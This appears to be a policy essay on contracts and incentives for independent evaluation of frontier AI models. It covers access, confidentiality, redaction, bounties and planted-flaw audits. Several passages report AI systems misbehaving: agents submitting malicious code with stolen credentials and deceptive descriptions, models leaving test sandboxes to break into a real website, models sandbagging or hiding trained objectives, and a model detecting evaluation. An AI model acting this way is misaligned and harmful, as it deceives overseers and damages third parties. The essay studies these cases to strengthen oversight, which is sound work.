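The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice because of gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. They could not query the unreleased internal model mainly responsible for the incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model's agents had written, but they couldn't rerun the model under changed conditions to learn why it had acted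 as it did.

METR thinks such investigations need deeper access than this. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain what each kind of access lets an evaluator detect. They propose three levels of access, which they think correspond to the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

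| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries and answers, sometimes the model's written reasoning, and minimal information about the model | Basic checks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| 2 | Some view of the model's internals, and substantial information | More targeted tests, which draw out abilities and weaknesses better | A significant jump in capability |
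| 3 | Full view of the internals, the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Even within the first level, what an evaluator can see affects what it can report. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might stop its release. The model answered almost every question correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning. In 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. An evaluator that saw only the answers would have reported the good result without knowing of this reason to doubt it.

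Query limits also hide rare behaviour. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000, an evaluator that can run 500 tasks before release has a 39% chance of seeing this at least once. It would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance. Level 2 access can help because the evaluator may see the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next words, which in some tests reveal an unlikely answer without thousands of attempts.

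Short access periods also limit what evaluators can find. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' time with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can write new tests, repair broken ones and repeat surprising results, which also benefits the developer by reducing false alarms.

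The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and others founded in 2025, has tried to set minimum conditions in AEF-1, a standard to which METR contributed (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*; METR, *Careers*). Besides its conditions on pay and recusal, AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It makes sense for access to depend on what is being tested, since testing whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests takes less access than testing whether a model would sabotage research. But Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 doesn't spell out when each kind of access is necessary. Unless the contract lets the evaluator decide what access is sufficient, the developer will decide.

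A stronger clause would specify the model version, the depth of access and the number of working days the evaluator gets before release. It would add back any days lost to the developer's technical faults and require the developer to keep the model available for repeat tests for some months. The developer may then have to delay a release, assign engineers to help and store an old or dangerous model. Twenty working days, for example, is four weeks, a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months.

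Evaluators also need some freedom to choose their tools. The investigators at OpenAI relied heavily on GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to read transcripts, and used about $400,000 of tokens, which the company paid for. One version of GPT-5.6 had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second AI analyst flagged the write-up as possibly overstating the concern.

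A contract could let evaluators use another company's model. The developer would reasonably object to sending its secrets to a competitor's servers, so the practical compromise is an openly available model run on the developer's own machines.

### The security case for limits

Developers have other reasons to be cautious about deep access besides the risk that an evaluator will work for a competitor next. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get around those filters, and that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design.

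Evaluators have had security problems too. METR's *Updates* describe two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Models can also go beyond the limits of a test. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described two cases in which its models had done so during hacking tests run by outside evaluators. In the first, UK AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. In the second, at the security company Irregular, which tests models, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into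 the real one.

Both failures were in the test environment, so they are better arguments for controlling where tests take place than for limiting what evaluators can see. Charnock and colleagues think methods from other industries can probably handle most of the risk. For example, an evaluator could use an account that expires automatically and opens only the files needed for the task.

METR already restricts information internally. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers working on an unreleased model may see its output, and that everyone refers to the model by an animal codename. Such measures take time and money, which METR can find more easily than a university group can. A contract that demanded the same security for every test would exclude smaller evaluators from work that poses little risk.

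### Confidentiality

In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company published excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who test models before release. The terms for the Hugging Face investigation may have been different, but the excerpts are a rare look at what evaluators sign:

- OpenAI's confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement.
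- It also includes unreleased models and everything they produce. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish.
- The evaluator may use its results for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing.
- In one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after the disclosure. Trade secrets are an exception and stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

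OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy and tries to enable publication. METR, Apollo and Irregular have published reports after such a review. But the published wording doesn't list the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval, and it sets no deadline for a decision. An evaluator working under these terms has no right to publish its conclusions without OpenAI's approval.

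The definition of an unreleased model matters most when a developer never releases the model. Some of the most serious risks come from models that a company uses only internally, such as the main model in the Hugging Face incident. Under the first of these excerpts, an evaluator that finds such a model deceiving its users must keep the finding confidential until OpenAI agrees to publication. The two-year limit, where it applies, would usually come too late for the finding to influence how the company uses the model.

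A better clause would let the developer keep its code, training methods and customer data confidential, but not the existence, frequency or severity of any problem the evaluator finds. However, competitors may then learn what an unreleased model can do, and the developer may face bad publicity before the product is on sale.

The terms of the deal should not be confidential either, as the FrontierMath case shows. Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about its role.

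In January 2025, after one of Epoch's contractors complained publicly, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged the mistake. The contract had barred Epoch from revealing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder to be able to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

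Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems or that Epoch had changed a result. The damage came from secrecy about facts that would have been easy to disclose at the start. The contributors couldn't decide whether to work on those terms, and readers of the December score didn't know they were relying on a verbal promise. A clause that exempts funding, ownership and data access from confidentiality does a developer very little harm, since at most competitors learn a few months earlier what it is interested in.

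### Draft review and delay

Developers have good reasons to read a report before it is published. They can correct misunderstandings, and they may notice that a harmless-looking detail reveals a secret. But if the report also needs the developer's approval, the developer can use that power to bargain over the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. A contract could allow one review of ten working days, in which the developer could point out errors, request redactions on grounds listed in the contract, and write a response for publication with the report. The evaluator would decide which corrections to accept. After the ten days, the evaluator could publish. The developer would lose control over the timing and might have to answer awkward questions in the week of a planned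 product launch.

Without a deadline for its comments, a developer can delay publication long enough to have the same effect as refusing it. Taking 15 working days over each of three drafts adds nine weeks, even if the developer objects to nothing. Outside reviews can be slow anyway. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on 8 May, and its reviews of the August report came out only in October and November. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic caused any of the delay, since careful work also takes time. But a review published months late may cover a model that the developer has already replaced.

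Long exchanges between reviewer and developer can also improve both the developer's report and the review. METR (2025) notes that Anthropic's first sabotage risk report and METR's review of it each went through several revisions. But readers can't tell whether a milder final version reflects better evidence or a persuasive developer. METR made this easier to judge in 2026 by publishing the original and updated versions of its review of the February report side by side.

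### Termination and refusal of future access

A developer that can end an engagement at any time can wait for the first results before deciding whether to let the evaluation continue, which is a form of ratings shopping. Suppose ten evaluators begin work and three find serious problems. If the developers end those three engagements and the contracts forbid the evaluators from mentioning that they took place, the public sees only the seven clean reports.

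A contract can protect the evaluator by allowing early termination only for specific causes, such as a security breach. If the engagement does end early, the contract should let the evaluator publish that fact and what it had found by then. The developer risks having to continue for some weeks with an evaluator it considers incompetent, but a short engagement limits that risk.

A developer can also pressure an evaluator by refusing the next engagement, which is harder to prevent and works even on evaluators that take no fee. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, but never one that depends on the outcome. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, who may decline. Whether or not they take the money, OpenAI controls their access and reviews their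 publications.

A commenter on the Hugging Face report argued that nobody should call it independent. If OpenAI disliked what METR or Redwood wrote, the commenter said, it could withdraw the arrangement, limit future access, stop supplying free tokens or leave them out of the next investigation. The commenter still praised the investigators for what they achieved on those terms.

There is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer and keep its access. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that a section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It wrote that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and review two sections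 of the next Risk Report.

So an unwelcome conclusion doesn't always end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. But this example involves only one developer and one well-known evaluator, whose exclusion the press would have noticed. A smaller evaluator that received no invitation after a critical report would have trouble proving why.

The usual confidentiality rules make such refusals even harder to see. METR trains its staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because this would let others work out by elimination which models they do have. The rule protects developers' secrets, but outsiders may not learn that a developer has refused METR access unless METR announces it.

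A contract could guarantee the evaluator access to every major model for two or three years and require a public notice, with reasons, whenever the developer refuses access. The evaluator would then have less to lose by reporting a problem. But the developer would have to keep an evaluator whose work might get worse, so the contract would need to let it end the arrangement early if an outside party approves. Illinois has put rules on access and redaction into law, so the parties no longer have to negotiate some of these terms.

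Evaluators can also test models after release without the developer's permission. METR has assessed models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series with no company involvement. Evaluators can still do this if a developer refuses them access, but it is a poor substitute for early access. Charnock and colleagues point out that a public model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that any harm may already have begun.

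### Telling redaction from suppression

Even an evaluator with a strong publication right should withhold some information. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency by default. UK AISI summarises the proposal's exceptions, which include test data on biological or chemical weapons and hacking, and details of jailbreaks. Publishing these could help an attacker or spoil the test, because future models may learn the answers in training. Trade secrets and users' private data also deserve protection.

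Suppression removes information because it is embarrassing. The same passage may contain both embarrassing information and details that should be redacted for security. If an evaluator finds a jailbreak that defeats a biological-weapons filter in 80% of attempts, the wording of the attack should stay secret, but the success rate should be published. A developer that cites security to delete the whole passage is suppressing the finding.

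Readers can't see the deleted text, so they need other ways to judge. The simplest is to mark every redaction and give a reason. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it had the full text and could compare it with the public version. Anthropic had made five redactions and marked each with a footnote. METR (2026) assessed them on four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much;
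- whether METR agreed with the public reasons for removing it;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- whether any of them affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report.

The last point is the most useful for catching suppression, because a developer gains most from removing the evidence behind a criticism. In the 2025 review, METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked.

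A contract can limit how long a redaction lasts when the danger of publishing is temporary. The wording of a jailbreak could stay secret until the developer has fixed the weakness, or for 90 days at most, while instructions for making a weapon would stay secret indefinitely. The limit gives a developer less reason to redact a finding merely because it would look bad now, though the developer could still keep it secret for a few months around a launch.

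If the two sides disagree, someone else has to decide, so the contract could name an arbiter, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser or a government AI institute, to read the disputed text and rule within a week. OpenAI's published excerpts don't mention an arbiter. One more outsider would learn the secret, but that risk seems small compared with letting the developer judge its own case. After a typical ruling, the report might read: "Text of attack withheld to prevent misuse until the developer fixes the filter. Success rate: 80%. The conclusion does not change."

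The evaluator can also sign a statement about what its report leaves out. Wijk and colleagues stated on the first page of the Hugging Face report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing "important to our conclusions". This makes it unlikely that the company cut a major finding from the draft, because a false statement would put the investigators' reputations at risk. The statement can't cover evidence the investigators never saw or questions they weren't allowed to ask.

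METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discloses that METR had seen non-public evidence, some of it through other work with Anthropic, that the Risk Report left out. The review does not assess whether the omission was appropriate. Besides the redactions, a fuller statement would list what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, and what it knew but had no permission to use.

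### When the developer does not act

An evaluator who finds a danger that is growing now first needs an answer from the developer, because publishing a report months later doesn't help much. OpenAI set a useful precedent when it prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It asked outside reviewers to assess its method for estimating what a malicious user could turn the model into, then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had not adopted the others. A contract could require such a reply to every serious finding within, say, ten working days.

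If the developer doesn't reply, or its reply is unconvincing, the evaluator should be able to go to the developer's board, then to a regulator or government institute, and finally to the public. The deadlines should depend on the danger. The deadline for a weak safety filter might be weeks, but if an agent is breaking into another company's systems, that company should be warned within hours.

The incidents at UK AISI and Irregular show that evaluators also need deadlines for notifying the developer. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. UK AISI noticed unusual activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI has said it will set up clearer processes with its outside testers for notification and escalation. A good contract would also specify when the evaluator may warn someone other than the developer.

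OpenAI's published terms leave little room for an evaluator to warn a regulator voluntarily. One excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided that the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A voluntary warning is not a required disclosure, so an evaluator that gives one might be breaking its contract, at least where no law protects it. The protective clause would permit confidential reports of serious dangers to named public bodies. The drawback for the developer is that an official may learn about a weakness before it is fixed, and some reports will be false alarms.

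In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals, including contractors, from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. But a model can be dangerous without breaking any law, and a lawsuit can ruin someone even if they would eventually win. The contract should therefore bar the developer from making claims against the evaluator's individual staff for good-faith reports through the agreed channels.

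An evaluator's staff may also need protection from their own employer. METR tells its staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information, and to avoid sweeping judgements outside official communications. This is prudent, since a careless remark could reveal a secret and make METR lose its access. But if an employee sees something inside a developer that makes them think a METR report was too soft, they can't say so publicly.

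A dissenting team member needs someone to take the objection to, perhaps the evaluator's own board or an outside adviser who has signed the same confidentiality agreement. Reports could also record that a team member dissented without naming them, though in a team of three the developer would soon guess who it was.

### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

Many researchers have no contract to protect them. They test public models through ordinary accounts, and the terms of service often forbid the attacks a serious safety test requires. The company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Their work still matters because companies can't choose them and don't approve their reports. In *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Stanford HAI's account of a workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence warns that evaluations can be biased when companies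 write their own tests and grade themselves.

The idea of a safe harbour for such work in AI goes back to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Under a technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this work. The second commitment is necessary because losing an account ends the research as effectively as a lawsuit would, with no court to hear an appeal.

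*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, covers what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It calls for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a way to pass reports on to every company affected. An attack that works on one model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave other developers exposed.

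Adoption of safe harbours has been incomplete. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed them among the protections that policymakers and developers needed to create. They want "targeted" safe harbours that protect only researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, and that still leave victims someone to hold liable. This is stricter than a general amnesty. It also matters who decides what counts as good practice, because a developer with that power can withdraw the protection from a critic.

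The hacking incidents of 2026 have made that condition more important. A researcher who tested a chatbot in 2024 could do limited harm to others, but a capable agent may leave the test environment and break into a real website, as happened to Irregular. A developer's promise not to sue the researcher for attacking its model doesn't bind the website's owner.

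## Paying evaluators for the problems they find

A safe harbour protects researchers from lawsuits and bans, but it doesn't pay them for what they discover. A flat fee doesn't either. Evaluators with nothing to fear from reporting a problem still need a reason to search for one, and there are four main ways to provide a financial incentive.

| Design | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who judges | How people can game it |
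|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty | Usually the developer | A reported flaw within the published scope | Usually the developer | Researchers send piles of weak reports, or the developer narrows the scope and marks claims down |
| Discovery bonus on top of a fixed fee | Whoever commissions the evaluation | Each confirmed finding | The payer or an outside panel | The evaluator exaggerates or splits findings, or the payer bargains over which ones to confirm |
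| Pay for measured accuracy | Whoever commissions the evaluation | Results that match a back-check or a known answer | The back-checker, or whoever holds the answers | The evaluator works only on what the payer measures, or colludes with the checker |
| Whistleblower award | A public body, out of penalties | A tip that leads to a penalty | A regulator or court | Insiders wait for the harm, and the award, to grow |

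Suppose a hidden instruction in an email can make a company's AI agent leak the reader's files. In an open bounty, a researcher who finds the leak has not yet been paid for their work. They report it, and the developer decides whether it is in scope, tries to reproduce it and decides how much to pay. An evaluator with a discovery bonus has already earned a fee for its time and gets the bonus once someone confirms the leak.

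Under accuracy pay, the evaluator earns nothing for finding the leak itself, but its fee rises if a second team gets the same results. Gujarat paid its pollution auditors this way. A whistleblower award would go to an employee who told a regulator that the company had illegally hidden the leak. The employee would be paid only after the regulator had collected a penalty, perhaps years later.

The designs also pay for different amounts of searching. In the earlier example, a search cost $0.2m and one system in five had a problem. Someone who cared only about money would start such a search only if the bounty exceeded $1m. At the same odds, a $50,000 bounty justifies only $10,000 of work. A company that offers a bounty will therefore mostly get quick searches, plus some longer ones by people who enjoy the work or want the reputation. A fixed fee lets an evaluator survive a run of searches that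 find nothing, and the bonus gives it a reason to search hard.

### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI at first kept the behaviour of its models out of its bounties. When it opened a programme for security bugs in 2023, it asked researchers to send safety issues elsewhere because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. Programmes for such issues now exist, but they pay less than security bounties:

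- OpenAI's security bounty covers ordinary software vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, critical ones now earn up to $30,000 and exceptional ones up to $100,000 before bonuses, which reward well-written reports and loyal researchers.
- OpenAI's safety bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened in March, covers hijacked agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope. Quinn gives the top price as $7,500.
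- OpenAI's private biology bounty pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set challenge. OpenAI doubled the price in July 2026. Researchers have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.
- Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. It also requires an application and a confidentiality agreement.
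- Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading developers, as described by Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

Companies publish little about the results. OpenAI rewarded 209 submissions to its security bounty between April 2023 and March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Outsiders can't determine from that count how serious the flaws were, how many valid reports the company turned down or how hard anyone searched.

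### Scope, judging and secrecy

A developer that runs its own bounty decides which problems people look for. None of the developers' programmes lists sabotaging research or hiding abilities from testers among the model behaviours it pays for, although OpenAI's safety bounty has a clause for other harmful actions by agents that might cover some cases. The developer also sets how reliable an attack must be to qualify. OpenAI pays for a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time, so an attack that works 20% of the time doesn't qualify, even though someone who tried it on five people's agents would have a 67% chance of hijacking at least one.

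In its first round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five biology questions with a single prompt, without triggering moderation. OpenAI could also give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. If 100 equally skilled researchers took part and there was a 50% chance that one of them would win, each could expect an average of $125 from the main prize.

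The developer also judges the claims. Anthropic decides what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion". Participants may say they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Anthropic underpaid or wrongly rejected a claim. A company can also stop accepting some kinds of report. Google temporarily did this with product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty, according to SecurityWeek.

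Events in June 2026 showed how much judgement is involved. Anthropic reported that government, private and internal testers had attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide.

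*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic maintained the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". The government lifted the controls after 19 days, once Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic may have been right about the severity, but if Amazon's researchers had been working for a bounty, Anthropic would also have set their pay based on its own low opinion of their finding.

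Developers have good reasons to run bounties themselves. They can reproduce a flaw quickly, they know whether it matters in their system, and many want to fix it. OpenAI has topped up some recent awards to match its new prices. These bounties can be very useful to the developer, but they are weaker evidence for everyone else, because an empty list of findings may only mean that the prize was too small or the scope too narrow.

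*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues on reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, begins with the limits of letting companies choose who evaluates their models. Companies have relied on their own teams and pre-approved contractors, who miss many kinds of real problems, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. Many flaws appear only when millions of people are using a model. More than 30 researchers are behind the proposal for safe harbours and wider disclosure, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. HackerOne supports the proposal and also wants bounties for AI flaws, though it has a commercial interest in bounties because it runs them for companies.

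The paper notes that flaws transfer between systems, which also affects how much a bounty should pay. If a jailbreak works on five developers' models and a report is worth $20,000 to each, a researcher who sends it to one company gets at most $20,000 for information worth $100,000. A shared programme could pay the full $100,000 and warn all five. Some of the infrastructure for this exists. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released a system that sends one report to everyone affected, but at the demonstration stage only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

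*AI Safety Bounties* predicts that bounties will work less well for AI safety than for cybersecurity because flaws in AI systems are harder to fix quickly. This weakens the case for using bounties to get flaws fixed more than the case for using them to gather evidence, since a regulator or customer may want to know about a flaw that nobody can fix yet.

### The cost of false alarms

Anyone who pays for findings will also receive wrong or trivial claims. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) noted that many reports to AI companies concerned problems that don't scale, such as a hard-to-guess series of questions that tricks one model. AI has since made plausible reports very easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI.

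The payment rule strongly affects how many false alarms an evaluator sends. Suppose an evaluator has 100 odd results that might be real problems. Ten have an 80% chance of being real, 20 have a 30% chance, and 70 have a 5% chance, so on average 17.5 are real. Checking a claim costs the payer $10,000, and writing one up costs the evaluator almost nothing.

| Payment rule | Claims sent | Real | False | Evaluator receives | Total cost per real problem, with checking |
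|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per claim | 100 | 17.5 | 82.5 | $1,000,000 | $114,000 |
| $50,000 per confirmed claim | 100 | 17.5 | 82.5 | $875,000 | $107,000 |
| $50,000 per confirmed claim, less $10,000 per rejected claim | 30 | 14 | 16 | $540,000 | $60,000 |

Paying only for confirmed claims does little to discourage weak ones, since filing them still costs the evaluator nothing. With the charge, the evaluator drops claims with a 5% chance of being real, which lose $7,000 on average, and keeps those with a 30% chance, which earn $8,000 on average.

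The charge also gives the evaluator a reason to investigate before it reports. If a lead has a 5% chance of being real and a $1,500 test would settle the question, the evaluator earns $1,000 on average by running the test and claiming only if the test confirms the problem. Without the charge, the evaluator would earn more by submitting the claim untested.

But a high charge also deters evaluators from reporting real problems. At $25,000 per rejected claim, the evaluator would also drop the leads with a 30% chance of being real, and the payer would hear of only 8 of the 17.5 problems. A reasonable rule is to charge the cost of checking for each rejected claim, and to pay the value of each real finding minus that cost. The evaluator then sends a claim exactly when its chance of being real times its value exceeds the cost of checking. The cut-off is one chance in six for a finding worth $60,000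 and one in 500 for a finding worth $5m, so evaluators should be able to report suspicions of the worst problems at very little risk to themselves.

Charges work better for professional evaluators than in open bounties, where an amateur might be unable to pay. A bounty could instead limit how many reports a newcomer may send, and raise the limit as their reports prove accurate. Whoever collects the charge should not also judge the claims, because a developer in both roles would save the $50,000 reward and collect the $10,000 charge each time it rejected a valid finding.

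### Many small findings or one large one

A flat price per finding leads evaluators to easy problems. If every finding pays $5,000, an evaluator who finds one minor flaw a day earns $5,000 a day. One who spends 20 days searching for a severe flaw, with a 50% chance of success, earns an average of $125 a day. The price for the severe flaw would have to be $200,000, or 40 times as much, to match the daily earnings from minor flaws. An evaluator can also split one weakness into several reports, so a bounty should pay once for each underlying cause.

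Weighting by severity needs a scale that people can apply consistently. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks used in hacking, on which it had been working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from 0 to 4, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Four scores determine the level:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
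- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

If a level 1 jailbreak earned $1,000 and each level paid five times as much as the one below, a level 4 jailbreak would earn $125,000.

Anthropic designed the scale to help companies and governments discuss risk, and it would need changes before anyone used it to set pay. A jailbreak scores zero for ease of obtaining it if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. That makes sense as a measure of danger, but using it to set pay would penalise researchers for hard work and discretion. The scale also compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time of assessment, so a judge could reduce an award by waiting until other models caught up. A payment scheme could leave out the score for ease of obtaining the jailbreak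 and fix the level as of the day the report arrives.

It also matters who applies the scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the top level of the draft scale, so Anthropic both helped define the threshold and judged whether any jailbreak of its own model had met it.

### Planted flaws

Bonuses for real problems depend partly on luck, because a careful evaluator may be assigned a sound system. This luck is removed if someone plants a known flaw in a test system and the payer checks whether the evaluator finds it. In the earlier example, the bonus had to exceed $0.9m because the chance of a problem was one in five. With a planted flaw, any bonus above the $0.2m cost of the search is enough, provided that a proper search would find the flaw. The payer spends about as much on average, but the evaluator's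 income is much steadier.

In 2025, Anthropic planted a flaw in a version of Claude to test whether its own researchers could find it. It trained the model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training instead of helping users. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that Anthropic taught the model 52 fictional biases of these graders, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to hide its objective when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

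Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and samples of its training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model queries and failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, said such audits take teams "a few days". One trick that worked was having the model write the user's next message instead of its own, since it had been trained to keep the objective secret only in its role as an assistant.

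Four teams and one model are too few to establish a detection rate, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a later Anthropic project, gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can repeat it without remembering the answer. A single agent solved it 13% of the time. Combining the results of many agents raised this to 42%, though the researchers had also used the challenge to develop the agents. Another agent uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

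*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test run by UK AISI. One team trained five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities in some tests. The other three had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, that could cause false alarms. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it still classified only two of the five correctly.

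Anthropic's methods did better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Using about 2,100 transcripts produced by an automated agent, a human auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Anthropic planted the flaws, supplied the auditor and published the score, so the result is little evidence of how outsiders would do.

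*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection so far, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. With that tool, the agent succeeded in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool gave little or no advantage on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from examples and had stronger training against confessing. A detection rate therefore depends on the method used to plant the flaw as well as on the evaluator's skill.

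These exercises paid no bonus for right answers, but their scoring rules show why a payment scheme has to account for wrong guesses. In *AuditBench*, the agent may make ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is correct. Under a scheme that paid $50,000 for each confirmed claim and deducted $10,000 for each rejected one, an evaluator with one right guess and nine wrong ones would lose $40,000.

The UK AISI exercise required the team to avoid false alarms as well as catch the sandbagging models. Under the same prices, the team would have earned $20,000 for its first attempt, while someone who accused all five models without testing any would have earned $70,000. When two models in five have a planted flaw, the charge for each false alarm has to exceed $33,000 to make accusing every model unprofitable.

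Planted flaws can also help readers estimate how many real problems an evaluator missed. Software engineers call this error seeding. If an evaluator finds 6 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, there are probably about 20 real flaws, 8 of them still undiscovered. The estimate is rough, because finding 6 of 10 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%.

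The main way to game such a scheme is to treat planted flaws differently from real ones. An evaluator could learn to recognise the traces that this kind of training leaves and search only for those. A developer that planted the flaws could choose easy ones to make a friendly evaluator look good, or leak the answers. An outside body should therefore plant the flaws, vary its methods and mix the altered models with unaltered ones. It also has to allow for differences in access, so that an evaluator doesn't lose pay because the developer let it only send queries, which was all the fourth team could do in 2025.

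### Awards to whistleblowers

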